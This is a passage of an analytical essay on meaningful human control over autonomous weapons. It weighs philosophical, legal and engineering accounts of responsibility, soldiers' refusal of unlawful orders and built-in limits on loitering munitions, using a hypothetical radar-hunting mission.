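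Ekelhof's mission also shows why it is hard to rely on the person at the trigger to refuse a bad attack. Her pilot has no information of his own, so he could refuse only by distrusting his superiors. Ekelhof notes that when targets appear unexpectedly, a pilot may not even know what kind of target he is striking. An organisation can control its attacks well and still leave the person who launches them with almost no grounds to refuse.

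### Responsibility that several people share

The philosopher Seumas Miller (2025) tries to explain how, if many people control an attack, they can all be responsible for it. He accepts that machines can control things in the limited sense that they take in data, select among options, correct themselves and act with some independence. He thinks human control also requires that the controller understand what she controls and why it matters morally, be free to act otherwise, and respond to moral reasons as moral reasons.

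Miller argues that software can only follow stand-ins for those reasons. Someone might program a robot to shoot only at armed bipeds in light-blue uniforms with no other bipeds close by. The rule may often give the right answer, but the robot does not know that it is sparing bystanders. Miller also doubts that any physical description will reliably match a moral one.

Miller's main example is a drone strike. A soldier on the ground reports a man who seems to be burying a roadside bomb. A drone sends back close-up pictures, analysts correctly conclude that he is, the commander gives the order, and the operator fires. Miller calls this a joint action because each person does their part believing that together they will achieve a shared end. Each is responsible for that part and, jointly with the others, for the killing, so adding a fifth person to the crew doesn't reduce everyone's responsibility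 to a fifth.

Institutional responsibility, unlike moral responsibility, comes with a role, and organisations can design roles. An army may hold the commander alone formally answerable for a strike even though her whole crew shares the moral responsibility. Miller argues that organisations can close responsibility gaps by redesigning roles, since people who take on a role acquire duties nobody had before.

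The outdated hospital map in the radar hunt is the kind of gap Miller has in mind. Suppose the unit makes one intelligence officer responsible for confirming every protected site within six hours of a launch, and gives her the staff and contacts to do it. She is then at fault if she doesn't check, though the fault is largely her superiors' if they took away her staff. Miller would also consider criminal liability for a whole unit when its members jointly cause a very bad outcome, with heavier penalties for commanders. The unit could include people whose only fault was failing to stop or report the others.

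Miller wants both the roles and the technology designed so that morally competent people can use their judgement, so he looks closely at weapons that act by themselves but that a person can override. Sometimes a crew has enough time and information to judge each engagement. On a warship facing a squadron of attacking aircraft, far from any civilians, nobody can judge each aircraft separately, but the commander can decide whether to start or stop the defence as a whole. If a lone suicide pilot is approaching a city with an enormous bomb, someone may be able to press the override but have no time to make an informed decision. Miller thinks the weapons defending the warship and the city may both be justified, depending on the stakes, and holds the commanders who deploy them responsible for the results.

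Miller disagrees with Wood and would prohibit weapons that nobody can override. He finds it hard to see why anyone would leave out an override they could include. Jamming is a fairly good reason, since enemies are likely to jam radios around their air-defence radars. On Miller's view, a commander who expects to have no link to the weapon should not launch it, so she will sometimes lose a lawful target.

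### Schwarz's doubts about human judgement

Miller assumes that people who have a well-designed role, time and information can think for themselves. Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, doubts they can do so inside a fast digital system. In the ICRC's *The (im)possibility of meaningful human control for lethal autonomous weapon systems*, she argues that technology changes how people think and what they notice. Smartphones, for example, have changed what their owners pay attention to in ways that landlines never did.

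Schwarz's argument is partly psychological. People handle routine events with quick, automatic reasoning, in which they overlook doubts and missing evidence. They keep slow deliberation for decisions that seem new or weighty. A machine that produces one plausible answer after another encourages the quick kind. Schwarz adds that an AI system works only with what somebody has turned into data. It may recognise a chair or a cat very well, but enmity and friendship are much harder to label. People also struggle to find out why a complex system did what it did. She cites the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms wiped 600 points off the Dow Jones index in minutes and investigators needed years to work out the cause.

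Speed makes all this worse. Phalanx, a gun system that defends ships, detects, evaluates and responds to a threat within seconds. In *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control*, Schwarz concludes that the operator becomes one element within the system. One of her examples is ATLAS, a US Army programme for ground vehicles that aims to find, identify and engage targets three times faster than crews can manually. The crew still chooses, but from a list of "objects of interest", and is unlikely to think about anything that isn't on it.

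If Schwarz is right, the problem she describes weakens social conditions as well as abort buttons. Miller's role descriptions would assign responsibility to people who have lost much of their ability to exercise it. Schwarz allows that training and experience might overcome automatic reasoning, but she suspects that operators of AI systems will struggle to form an accurate picture of how those systems fail. Experiments can measure how often trained people defer to the machine.

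Her argument is weaker where people have time. A commander who plans a two-hour search the evening before isn't racing a machine, and can ask a colleague who has a telephone but no planning software whether anything in the box has changed. For the radar hunt, I would therefore draw a narrower conclusion than hers, that people should make the important judgements before launch and with some information that the software didn't select.

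### When the law requires a soldier to disobey

Miller holds that an operator who fires on orders still chooses to fire, and ought not to if the attack would be unlawful. Military law can also hold soldiers responsible for obeying an unlawful order, but the order's being unlawful is not enough. A former US military lawyer explains the American test in the Deccan Herald, using the case of William Calley, a lieutenant charged over the My Lai massacre in Vietnam. Calley said he had been following orders. The court ruled that obedience to an unlawful order excuses a soldier unless he knew the order was unlawful, or a person of "ordinary sense and understanding" would have known. Lawyers call an order manifestly unlawful if such a person would have known it was unlawful.

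Australian law is much the same. In *Autonomous systems, superior orders and manifest unlawfulness*, Brendan Walker-Munro quotes a statute that protects people who obeyed an unlawful order only if they did not know, and could not reasonably have known, that it was unlawful.

The former military lawyer offers two examples. In the first, a company commander tells a platoon leader to shoot a prisoner suspected of organising suicide bombings. The platoon leader must refuse, because killing a prisoner is plainly illegal. In the second, troops ask a pilot to bomb a farmhouse where they say insurgents are hiding. The pilot asks whether civilians are inside, and hears that he is cleared to engage and that a military lawyer is in the operations centre. The author thinks the pilot should drop the bomb, since he can't see into the house and others have made a judgement in good faith.

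Between the obvious crime and the lawful order lies a large area of doubt:

| What a court later finds | Soldier who obeyed | Soldier who refused |
|---|---|---|
| The order was obviously unlawful | Has no excuse | Did what the law requires |
| The order was unlawful, but not obviously | Has an excuse, unless she knew | Had no duty to obey |
| The order was lawful | Committed no offence | Risks punishment for disobedience |

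A soldier who is unsure whether an order is lawful has good reason to obey it. Suppose she thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that a court would find the order unlawful. If she refuses and faces trial, she has a 40 per cent chance of conviction. If she obeys, the risk is small, because she suspects the order is unlawful but doesn't know it. Lawyers for Senator Mark Kelly said in a 2026 case against the Pentagon that American law also presumes orders are lawful unless they are patently illegal (Rizzo, *Judge halts Hegseth's bid to punish Sen. Kelly for video message*).

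Autonomous weapons leave soldiers in doubt about the legality of more orders. "Shoot the prisoner" is plainly illegal, but "launch four munitions into this box" sounds the same whether the box is empty farmland or contains a hospital in a school. Whether the order is lawful depends on who is in the box and how the sensors behave. A crew member may know neither, and his excuse for obeying gets stronger as the army tells him less.

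Training can reverse that incentive. If instructors have taught a crew that the munition sometimes mistakes a weather station for a radar, the crew can no longer say that it could not reasonably have known the risk of launching beside a weather station.

Walker-Munro thinks soldiers still have a duty to disobey unlawful orders when autonomous systems are involved, but that this duty requires more of them than before. They must be aware that they might receive an unlawful order, be willing to ask about it, and seek clarification when an order is ambiguous. He wants them trained in how a system reaches its recommendations, though they needn't understand the software in depth, since airline passengers trust an autopilot without knowing how it works. He also wants procedures for challenging the system's data and checks against other sources, such as satellites or people on the ground.

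The autopilot comparison is too generous because airliners fly familiar routes and nobody is trying to fool their instruments, while a munition may meet new terrain and decoys. Walker-Munro himself warns that a system's past reliability doesn't guarantee its future performance.

### Illegality, conscience and mercy

A soldier who refuses an unlawful order says that the law forbids the attack. Soldiers also refuse orders on other grounds, and armies have reason to treat those refusals differently.

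A selective conscientious objector refuses to take part in a particular war or mission, or to use a particular weapon, because she believes it is wrong even if it is lawful. A sergeant who will not operate any weapon that picks its own targets is one example. The law protects her less than it protects a pacifist. In *Gillette v. United States* (1971), the US Supreme Court held that the exemption for conscientious objectors covered only people who opposed all war. Walker-Munro likewise ties the duty to disobey to mistakes of fact, not of morality.

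The former military lawyer explains that armies resist selective objection because soldiers rarely have access to the intelligence or the legal knowledge needed to judge whether a war is justified, and because the Nuremberg judges after the Second World War held leaders, not common soldiers, responsible for starting wars. He admits that a legal opinion can't remove the moral discomfort of those who have to fight. When soldiers object to a weapon, a unit can accommodate them without settling the moral question. It can ask its crews beforehand and transfer those who object, which is far easier than replacing someone at the launcher.

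A soldier may also choose not to fire on an enemy, out of pity or for no clear reason, even when she thinks the attack is lawful and justified. The legal scholars Shany and Shereshevsky argued in June 2025 that this choice is an important part of the law of war. International humanitarian law forbids some attacks and permits others, but it generally doesn't require anyone to attack. It limits how much harm is lawful, and actual harm can stay below that limit because people hold back. If soldiers would spare two of ten lawful targets, a machine programmed to strike every lawful target would do more harm without breaking the law.

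They also argue from dignity. As long as a human decides, both the attacker and the person under attack can believe that another outcome is still possible. They cite Michael Walzer's stories of soldiers who caught an enemy naked and could lawfully have shot him, but didn't.

Shany and Shereshevsky acknowledge some of the argument's limits. People who are free to show mercy may also act from fear or revenge. A machine that greatly reduced civilian harm might be worth having even if it never spared anyone, so they don't insist on a ban. Decision-support software worries them less, because a person who receives a recommendation can still decline it. They don't dwell on the fact that a direct order takes away a soldier's choice to show mercy, even if the law of war leaves it open. If armies want room for mercy, commanders have to leave it in their orders, for instance by authorising a strike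 without requiring one.

### What the crew would need in order to refuse

Suppose a sergeant in the commander's crew hears over the radio that the hospital has moved into the school. Minutes later the commander, who hasn't heard, orders a launch into a box that includes the school. Several conditions have to be met before the sergeant can refuse for a good reason and in time to affect the launch.

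He needs to know what the munitions are likely to strike. That includes where the patients are, what the target profile matches and which harmless objects it tends to mistake for radars. He learned about the move by luck. The unit could rely less on luck by giving crews recent pictures of the area and a way to contact whoever tracks hospitals and shelters. When intelligence is too secret to share, the crew at least needs to know what the planners checked and when.

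He needs time. If the radars will move in five minutes and confirming the radio report takes eight, the commander has to choose between launching without confirmation and losing her targets. Planning earlier would have avoided the choice. After launch, he has thirteen seconds during a dive, which is enough to press an abort button if he already knows about the school but far too little to find out about it.

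The sergeant also needs authority to stop the attack. A useful rule would let any crew member halt a launch by giving a specific reason, and let only a named officer lift the halt. Engineers can support the rule with a launcher that needs two people to turn a key, so that nobody can bypass the sergeant and launch alone. Without the rule, however, the commander can order the sergeant to turn his key.

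Protection from punishment is harder to arrange. Under the ordinary law of orders, the sergeant is safe only if a court agrees with him. But the radio report may be false, and if a unit demotes people for honest mistakes, its soldiers will soon stop reporting that hospitals have moved. So the protection must cover reasonable objections that turn out to be wrong. It must also cover more than formal charges, since a bad evaluation or a miserable posting can punish him just as effectively.

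Finally, someone has to hear the sergeant's case, preferably someone other than the commander who gave the order. A duty lawyer could do this within minutes. But when the pilot above the farmhouse asked whether civilians were present, he was told only that a lawyer was there and that he was cleared. If the lawyer in the radar hunt approved the plan using the old map, her approval did not account for the school. She has to consider the new report and tell the sergeant what she concluded. If she confirms the order and he still refuses, a court can examine the evidence later, but that will be too late to help anyone in the box.

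These conditions work together, so a unit gains little from having most of them. If each of the five were met 80% of the time, independently of the others, all five would be met only about a third of the time. In real units they probably fail together, because a commander who leaves no time for questions often also punishes people for asking them.

### Rare refusals and shared blame

Soldiers have strong reasons not to refuse orders, and armies have strong reasons to discourage refusal. The former military lawyer argues that nobody can fight a war if every soldier acts as an independent legal check on every order. For example, if five people can each cancel a launch, and each wrongly objects to 2 per cent of lawful launches, they will cancel almost 10 per cent of them. The remedy is to make an objection trigger a short check instead of a cancellation. Some targets will escape during the check,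 but many fewer than if every objection cancelled the launch.

Supporters can add that the possibility of refusal may make commanders more careful even when no one refuses. A commander who knows her crew might object has a reason to update the map before she gives the order. This is plausible, but Miller's argument is philosophical and Walker-Munro's is legal, and neither includes figures on how often soldiers refuse or how commanders respond. Based on these arguments, refusal seems to be more a last check on a well-planned attack than a substitute for planning.

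Sharing responsibility among many people can also lead each of them to assume that someone else has checked. Suppose five people review the plan independently, and each has a 30 per cent chance of noticing the outdated map. The chance that at least one notices is about 83 per cent. If each relaxes because four others are looking, and the individual chance falls to 5 per cent, the combined chance drops to about 23 per cent, which is lower than the 30 per cent chance of one careful reviewer working alone.

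Miller answers by assigning particular duties to particular people, which works well for the map. His idea of joint action fits a small crew better than a long supply chain. An engineer who labelled training images three years ago, for example, never shared the aim of destroying these radars. Miller can still hold her partly responsible if she knew that the weapon behaved unpredictably and let it go into service, but that responsibility comes from what she knew rather than from being part of the crew.

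Outsiders also object that they cannot inspect a command culture. An inspector can fly a munition towards a geofence and see whether it turns away, but she can't easily find out whether a sergeant dares to speak up. She could read the rules, training records and logs of halted launches, but a log with no halts may reflect either excellent planning or a crew too frightened to halt a launch. This is a serious disadvantage for a treaty between states that distrust each other. Built-in limits have some of the same problem, because an army can load different software after the inspector leaves.

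The hardest case is when the institution itself orders the wrongdoing. If Ukrainian officials are right that Russia aimed its experimental drones at civilian objects, clearer roles would have shown who was responsible, but they would not have protected the people at the petrol station. Legal advice can also fail, as in the American strikes on suspected drug boats in 2025, which the former military lawyer describes. The senior lawyer at US Southern Command apparently objected to the strikes, but more senior officials overruled him. Admiral Alvin Holsey, who led the command and had reportedly raised concerns, decided to step down.

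The US Justice Department also wrote a classified memorandum justifying the strikes. Jack Goldsmith, a former senior official there, called it a "golden shield" against prosecution for subordinates who stay within its guidance. So the government did hear an objection, but its response made it safer to obey. Even under the memorandum, troops may not kill prisoners, and a pilot who sees children on a boat may have to hold fire. But when an institution's leaders have already decided, a soldier who objects needs support from outside the chain of command, such as from courts and legislators.

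### The American dispute over illegal orders

In November 2025, while the boat strikes were under way, six Democratic members of Congress with military or intelligence backgrounds released a video for American troops. WBHM's *Judge temporarily blocks Pentagon action against Mark Kelly over illegal orders video* quotes Senator Mark Kelly, a retired Navy captain, telling the troops, "You can refuse illegal orders." The lawmakers didn't name a specific order. President Trump called their behaviour seditious and "punishable by DEATH".

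In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth censured Kelly for having "counseled disobedience" and began proceedings that could have reduced his retired rank and pay. Kelly sued. Federal prosecutors tried to indict all six lawmakers, but in February a grand jury refused. Two days later Judge Richard Leon blocked the Pentagon's action against Kelly, finding that it probably violated his right to free speech, as Bloomberg Law's *Pentagon Can't Punish Mark Kelly for 'Illegal Orders' Video* (2026) reports. Quoting a brief by former military leaders, Leon also wrote that the punishment would "further chill" the speech of other retired officers, according to States United's *Kelly v. Hegseth* (2026).

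The government appealed, arguing that Kelly had really encouraged troops to disobey lawful orders, which would leave his remarks unprotected. Two of the three appeal judges seemed unconvinced at a hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Court Leans to Mark Kelly Over Pentagon in Free-Speech Fight*. Cole (2026) reports in *Appeals court appears poised to reject Hegseth's bid to punish Mark Kelly* that one of them, Nina Pillard, said the Naval Academy teaches its students the same rule. The third judge showed some sympathy for the government. Goodlander and other members of Congress said in their brief, *Kelly v Hegseth Goodlander et al amicus brief* (2026), that they too had faced retribution for reminding troops of the duty. In mid-September the appeal was still open and the block on punishing Kelly remained in force, according to RadarOnline's *Pete Hegseth Blocked From Punishing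 Mark Kelly Over Military Speech* (2026).

The dispute has left the duty to refuse manifestly unlawful orders unchanged, but it has put pressure on the protection people need to act on that duty. A serving sergeant who sees a senator face a demotion for repeating the rule may reasonably wonder what would happen to someone who acted on it. Leon's ruling would not reassure him much, because it depends on Kelly being retired. Rizzo notes that the military may still punish people on active duty for insubordinate remarks.

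The former military lawyer, who defended the lawmakers, had a different criticism of the video. He wrote that troops already know they must refuse illegal orders, but need to know which orders are illegal. Senator Elissa Slotkin, who organised the video, said that serving soldiers had been asking her about their legal obligations. The sergeant with an unconfirmed radio report about a school needs to be told that he can refuse an illegal order, but he also needs someone who can tell him, in the next few minutes, whether the order he has been given is illegal.

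## Accounts that require both

The sergeant with the radio report needs a quick answer about his order and a weapon he can still control when the answer arrives. If the duty lawyer rules against the launch two minutes after the munitions have left, the patients are safe only if the crew can call the munitions back or a built-in limit covers the school. Several philosophers, engineers and lawyers therefore treat control as depending on both people and weapons. They disagree about how much each must contribute, and about what a weapon may do when nobody can communicate with it.

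### Tracking and tracing

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) starts from a theory of free will by the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza. They argued that a person is responsible for an ordinary act only if she has "guidance control", which has two conditions.

The mental process that leads a person to act must respond to reasons, so that in a fairly wide range of circumstances it would lead her to act differently if there were a strong reason to. An agoraphobic man who sees someone in trouble in the street but can't make himself go out fails this condition, because his phobia overrides a reason he accepts. The process must also be the person's own. She has to believe, on good evidence, that her choices affect the world and that others may judge her for the effects. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin meets this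 second condition, because she chose to rely on the coin and can't blame it for the result.

Fischer and Ravizza judge control by how the process would respond if the reasons were different. They do not require that the person could actually have brought about a different outcome, which makes their theory convenient for weapons that nobody can recall after launch.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat the weapon as part of the process through which a person acts, and turn the two conditions into these:

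- **Tracking:** the whole system of people and machines must demonstrably respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, however many layers of software and hardware lie between a person and the effects.
- **Tracing:** at least one person who helps to design, program, operate or deploy the system must understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must understand, or be in a position to understand, that others may legitimately judge her for those effects.

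The word "tracking" comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, in which a belief tracks a fact only if the belief would have been different had the fact been different. One good result is therefore little evidence of tracking. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe image software that correctly sorted photographs of wolves and huskies by detecting snow in the background, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. Similarly, four munitions could hit four real radars and still fail the tracking condition if they would also have hit a weather station in the same field.

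In the radar hunt, an attack can meet either condition without the other. Suppose the commander knows the munitions' weaknesses, accepts that she will answer for the strikes, and wants to spare the patients. An hour after launch, the hospital moves into the school, after jamming has cut the link. The attack meets the tracing condition because she understands the weapon and her responsibility for the strikes, but it fails the tracking condition because the munitions go on searching as before despite the new reason to spare the school. Wood, who rejects the tracking condition, would say that she still controls the attack.

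In another case, the link works and the munitions adjust to every relevant change, including the hospital's move. The commander received them that morning with an hour's instruction. She accepts responsibility for the strikes but doesn't really know what the munitions can and can't do. The engineers who built them know, but they assume that responsibility passed to the army on delivery. This meets the tracking condition but not the tracing condition, because nobody both understands the weapon and accepts responsibility for its use. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe much the same split between programmers and commanders, and call it a responsibility gap.

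Awkwardly, the attack also seems to meet the tracking condition if the commander cares nothing for the patients, because the jammed munitions then respond to all the reasons she has. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept this result in a similar case, where a commander knowingly uses a weapon that cannot comply with the law to gain a military advantage. They hold that she meets both conditions and is plainly guilty. On their view, control is necessary but not sufficient for the acceptable use of a weapon.

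That reply is consistent, but it depends heavily on what "relevant" means. They also say that the reasons to track may belong to designers, legislators or policymakers, and that people can disagree about whose reasons count. If a country decides that the reasons in its law of war count, regardless of what a commander wants, then her attack no longer meets the condition it met before.

Roorda had argued that a weapon stays under sufficient control with no one present at the moment of attack, provided that commanders follow a proper targeting procedure such as NATO's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree that control can be distant in time and space, and that an army needs rules about who answers for what. But they do not think a procedure can supply control, because they doubt that commanders understand enough. They cite a list by Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, of what a general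 would have to consider before using such a weapon. It includes the weapon's accuracy and explosive power, whether it can comply with the law in that particular place, how much supervision it needs, whether her staff can switch it off at once, whether the enemy can tamper with its software, and how well its operators are trained. A procedure can require her to consider all this without giving her the means to do so.

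One account divides responsibility for maintaining human control between users and designers. A pilot who relies on an automatic collision-avoidance system should check beforehand, or have others check, that the cockpit will let him do what he ought to do in an emergency. If he skips the check, he may be responsible for a crash that he can no longer prevent. If the designers made the check impossible, the responsibility moves to them.

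### Four properties for developers

Developers can't do much with the instruction to make a machine respond to moral reasons, so *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) derives four more specific properties from tracking and tracing. Its examples are self-driving cars and software that screens job applicants, but the properties also apply to the munitions.

1. **A moral operational design domain.** Car makers already specify the roads and weather in which an automated car can work. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues add where it ought to work. For the munitions, this could mean open farmland but not villages, even if the sensors perform equally well in both. The property mainly concerns the machine, which has to stay inside the domain, though people have to define it.
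2. **Compatible representations.** People and machines need matching pictures of the task, of their surroundings and of each other's abilities. If a driver thinks that the car is steering while the car's software has handed the steering to her, nobody is steering. This property concerns the link between people and machines.
3. **Matching ability, authority and responsibility.** This concerns the people above all. Machines can have abilities and some authority, but only humans can be responsible.
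4. **Traceable decisions.** This also concerns the link. Anyone who makes a morally important decision about the system should know at the time that she is responsible for it. After any outcome, investigators should be able to find the human decisions that led to it, which usually means that someone has to keep a log.

The third property has a simple form, which Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues take from earlier work on human–machine systems:

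ability ≥ authority ≥ responsibility

People should not have authority over what they can't control, or responsibility for what they have no authority over. An operator authorized to abort either of two munitions can't assess both in time if they dive at once, so her authority exceeds her ability. The army can give her fewer munitions to watch, or it can hold her responsible for less and make someone else responsible for the rest.

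### Who decides, and when

In *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (2023), van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues at the Dutch research organisation TNO examine how people and machines divide the work within a mission. They define a moral decision as one that affects human values, such as life, safety or privacy. In their view, people should make all such decisions, but a machine may carry out a decision that people made earlier. Their "team design patterns" are reusable plans of who does what, and in what order.

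In one pattern, a person takes over when a moral question comes up. For example, a drone surveys an area by itself at low altitude while a person watches what it sees. When she notices civilians, she takes over and decides whether to keep the drone low for a thorough search or send it higher to intrude less on their privacy. The pattern works only if she is watching, understands the situation and is ready to take over.

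In another pattern, she decides while preparing the mission. She works out that civilians may be present and forbids low flight over them, and the drone applies her rule during the flight. A further pattern combines an advance decision with a human decision just before the act. In the radar hunt, the commander would set the search box and the protected sites before launch. The munitions would then search, and a crew member would look at the picture and approve or refuse each dive.

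The patterns involve a tradeoff, since people have more time to think when they decide in advance but more recent information when they decide live. Van Diggelen and colleagues recommend making as many moral decisions as possible in advance and keeping live control for late changes.

Van Diggelen and colleagues admit that the line between carrying out a decision and making one is blurred, and they leave unclear cases to expert judgement. A guided torpedo carries out the decision of the people who launched it at a ship. A naval mine that explodes when it detects a certain type of ship leaves more undecided, and an unmanned vessel that attacks whatever its software classifies as a threat leaves still more. The loitering munitions seem closest to the mine, except that they move.

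Van Diggelen and colleagues also asked eight soldiers to walk on a treadmill through a virtual rescue mission with unarmed, dog-shaped robots. Some said that control mattered to them, but not if it meant approving many of the robot's activities. Participants also felt less in control when a robot was out of sight and they didn't know what it was doing. These responses are useful to designers, but the researchers had not yet assigned patterns to the teams, so the exercise doesn't show which pattern works best. They say that patterns support control but don't guarantee it, because the team or its organisation still has to provide the time and information.

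### Controls on the weapon, its surroundings and its users

Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020), in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, worked for the ICRC and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). They drew on a workshop that tried out fictional attacks on land, at sea and in the air, and sorted the available measures into three groups:

- controls on the weapon, such as restrictions on its targets, area, duration and effects, and fail-safe mechanisms;
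- controls on the environment, such as using the weapon only where there are no civilians, or keeping them out with barriers, warnings and exclusion zones;
- controls through human–machine interaction, such as supervision, the ability to intervene, and training.

Environmental controls are easy to overlook in a debate about machines and their operators because they change neither. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven similarly suggest that a city can give driverless cars a separate lane if they can't deal safely with cyclists. Armies already mark minefields and close stretches of sea to civilian ships. The commander in the radar hunt has less choice because she can't fence off areas behind enemy lines.

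Boulanin and colleagues say that the user must be reasonably certain of the weapon's effects in the place where she uses it, and must exercise her own judgement and intent in the specific attack. They think most foreseeable attacks need controls on the weapon, controls on its surroundings and human supervision, in proportions that depend on the circumstances. If an enemy can jam the link to the weapon, restrictions on targets and fail-safe mechanisms matter more. If incoming missiles arrive too fast for a sailor to assess each one, the weapon and its surroundings need stricter controls. Weapons aimed at people probably always need human supervision, because a soldier can surrender at any moment. For weapons aimed at objects, controls on the weapon and its surroundings may be enough in some narrow circumstances.

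The radar hunt does badly under this scheme. Jamming undermines supervision, and the commander cannot control the surroundings. Her control over the attack then depends almost entirely on the limits built into the munitions and on what she knew at launch.

Supervision is also expensive. Boulanin and colleagues cite a formula by Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke for the number of people needed to run a group of robots safely:

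people = vehicles + payloads + 1

The extra person is a safety officer. If each of the four munitions counts as a vehicle with one payload, the commander needs nine people. An army that bought the munitions to save on crews will not welcome this requirement.

The three kinds of control operate at different times, which raises the question of whether good planning can replace control during the attack. *Coupling levels of abstraction in understanding meaningful human control of autonomous weapons* (Umbrello, 2021) combines two levels of control. Umbrello takes the operational level from Ekelhof's work on targeting. It covers an army's briefings, target checks and rules of engagement. The design level comes from Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, and covers whether engineers have built a system that responds to the right people's reasons. Umbrello argues that a weapon constrained at both levels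 is never "fully" autonomous in the sense that people fear, so full autonomy in the technical sense is not a problem.

Boulanin and colleagues agree that control needs safeguards throughout the chain of command, but they insist that earlier human involvement cannot replace measures at the point of use, where someone has to judge the particular attack. Their argument is the stronger one when the weapon searches for its own targets. In Ekelhof's example, the bomb went to the one military compound the planners had vetted, whereas planners of the radar hunt can vet only the box the weapon will search.

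### Control that varies with the weapon

In *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, Amoroso and Tamburrini tried to specify more precisely when each degree of control is enough. Both belong to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which Horowitz and Scharre had criticised for demanding "full" awareness. Amoroso and Tamburrini accept that a single strict rule would ban some defensive systems that few people object to, and that a lax one would permit far too much.

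These accounts begin with the human operator's three roles. She serves as a fail-safe, preventing a malfunction from causing an attack on civilians or excessive harm. She makes accountability possible, because a court can establish what she knew and intended. She also acts as a moral agent, so that a person rather than a machine decides about someone's life, body or property. An operator who approves every strike without looking may still be held accountable in court, but she is useless as a fail-safe and hardly acts as a moral agent.

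Amoroso and Tamburrini then adapt a scale by the roboticist Noel Sharkey and say where each level is acceptable:

| Level | Who does what | When it is acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person selects the target and starts the attack | By default |
| 2 | Software suggests targets and a person chooses | By default |
| 3 | Software selects a target and a person must approve | For targets that planners identified beforehand, or in places without civilians, such as the high seas |
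| 4 | The weapon selects and attacks, and a person can abort | For defence against incoming shells and rockets |
| 5 | The weapon selects and attacks within a mission set in advance | Almost never |

States would have to agree on every exception to levels 1 and 2 and write it as an "if–then" rule. The "if" part covers the mission, its location and how the weapon works. Weapons need more control in attack than in defence, and more in a town than in a desert. Loitering, swarming and using machine learning to make decisions all make a weapon less predictable, so they count in favour of levels 1 and 2.

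Amoroso and Tamburrini count a level 5 attack as human-controlled only if the area and time are so tightly limited that the human really chooses the target. Their example is a salvo of missiles fired at one particular line of tanks. The missiles divide the tanks among themselves, but a person has already chosen the line. Amoroso and Tamburrini otherwise reject "boxed autonomy", in which a weapon is free to choose targets within set boundaries, and here they disagree with Wood. The radar hunt as planned is boxed autonomy with loitering, so they would rule it out. If a reconnaissance aircraft found a radar and the crew sent one munition to attack it, the same munition would be at level 1.

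Amoroso and Tamburrini use the Brimstone as their test case, a British missile that can search a "kill box" for targets without loitering. An early version worked only in this autonomous way. The rules of engagement for the war in Afghanistan did not allow it, and in 2007 the Royal Air Force asked for a modification that let a person pick the target with a laser. They conclude that even the armed forces that own such weapons do not always find them acceptable. Their conclusion is fair, but the example shows less than they suggest. Insurgents in Afghanistan often fought among civilians, and the same air force might have accepted a kill box around a tank column in open country.

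Boulanin and colleagues warn that at levels 2 and 3, a weapon is in effect autonomous if a person merely rubber-stamps the machine's calculation. To guard against this, Amoroso and Tamburrini want training that prepares operators to doubt the machine, and displays that present its information and reasons in terms people can understand. They acknowledged that deep neural networks mostly could not provide such explanations, and held that a weapon that cannot provide them is incompatible with meaningful human control.

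### Are the conditions too general?

Engineers cannot test whether a munition "responds to the relevant moral reasons" until someone lists those reasons and says how reliably it must respond. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues concede much of this. They write that their four properties do not translate directly into design guidelines, that a system with all four may still not be under meaningful human control, and that each setting needs its own study of how much of each property is enough.

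In their defence, they argue that a system entirely lacking one of the properties is not under meaningful human control, and that improving any of the properties increases control. A developer can use this to discover that the munitions keep no log, or that nobody has written down where they should not fly, but not to decide whether a search should last twenty minutes or two hours.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven likewise say that a reasonable threshold of reliability is needed in practice, and that it will vary with the purpose. The conditions become testable when someone with authority sets that threshold. If the commander's superiors require every munition to break off within five minutes of a credible report that patients have entered the box, engineers can design munitions to meet that rule and testers can check whether they do. Amoroso and Tamburrini come closest to writing rules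 of this kind, but states would first have to agree on them.

### Could a distant official satisfy tracing?

The tracing condition requires only one suitable person, at any stage from design to use. A procurement official could satisfy a literal reading of it by having read every test report on the munitions and accepting that people may blame him for what the munitions do. He would satisfy it even if he was asleep when the commander launched them and could not have stopped the strike, and even if nobody at the launcher understood the weapon. This weakness comes from guidance control, which does not require the power to bring about a different outcome.

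Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven partly answer this by saying that tracing requires people along the chain who are able and motivated to prevent unwanted outcomes, so its purpose is not just to find someone to blame. That aim is sensible, but they mention only understanding in their definition. The official could have prevented the strike months earlier by refusing to buy the munitions, and it isn't clear whether this counts.

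The other accounts handle his case better. The third property of Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues limits his responsibility to his authority and ability, so he can answer for putting the munitions into service but not for launching them at this box today. Boulanin and colleagues would add that even thorough involvement on his part does not replace judgement at the point of use. Miller reaches a similar result by giving each role its own duties. Tracing would be a stronger condition if it required, for each important decision, someone who understood it and had the power to decide otherwise.

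### Which gives way when they conflict?

Requiring both built-in limits and human judgement is harder when the two conflict. Suppose a geofence stops a weapon from diving at a radar beside a hospital, and the commander wants to lift the geofence because the radar is guiding missiles towards an aircraft with four people on board. She may be right that the law of proportionality permits the strike, or she may be deciding too quickly.

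Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues want humans, not machines, to decide when a system may leave its moral domain, so the limit is only as strong as the commander's judgement. For Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, the answer depends on whose reasons are relevant. If the geofence expresses a rule made by legislators, it may take priority over the commander's decision. Boulanin and colleagues explain which controls should become stricter when another is missing, but not which should prevail when two working controls conflict.

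A simple rule would settle many such conflicts: a strike goes ahead only if the limits allow it and a person with current information approves. Suppose, with invented numbers, that of the strikes that ought to be blocked, the geofence allows 10 per cent and the crew approves 40 per cent. If their errors are independent, only 4 per cent get past both. If the geofence also blocks 5 per cent of lawful strikes and the crew refuses 10 per cent, together they stop about one lawful strike in seven. If the crew relies on the same old map as the geofence, their errors are no longer independent, and the 4 per cent may rise towards 10.

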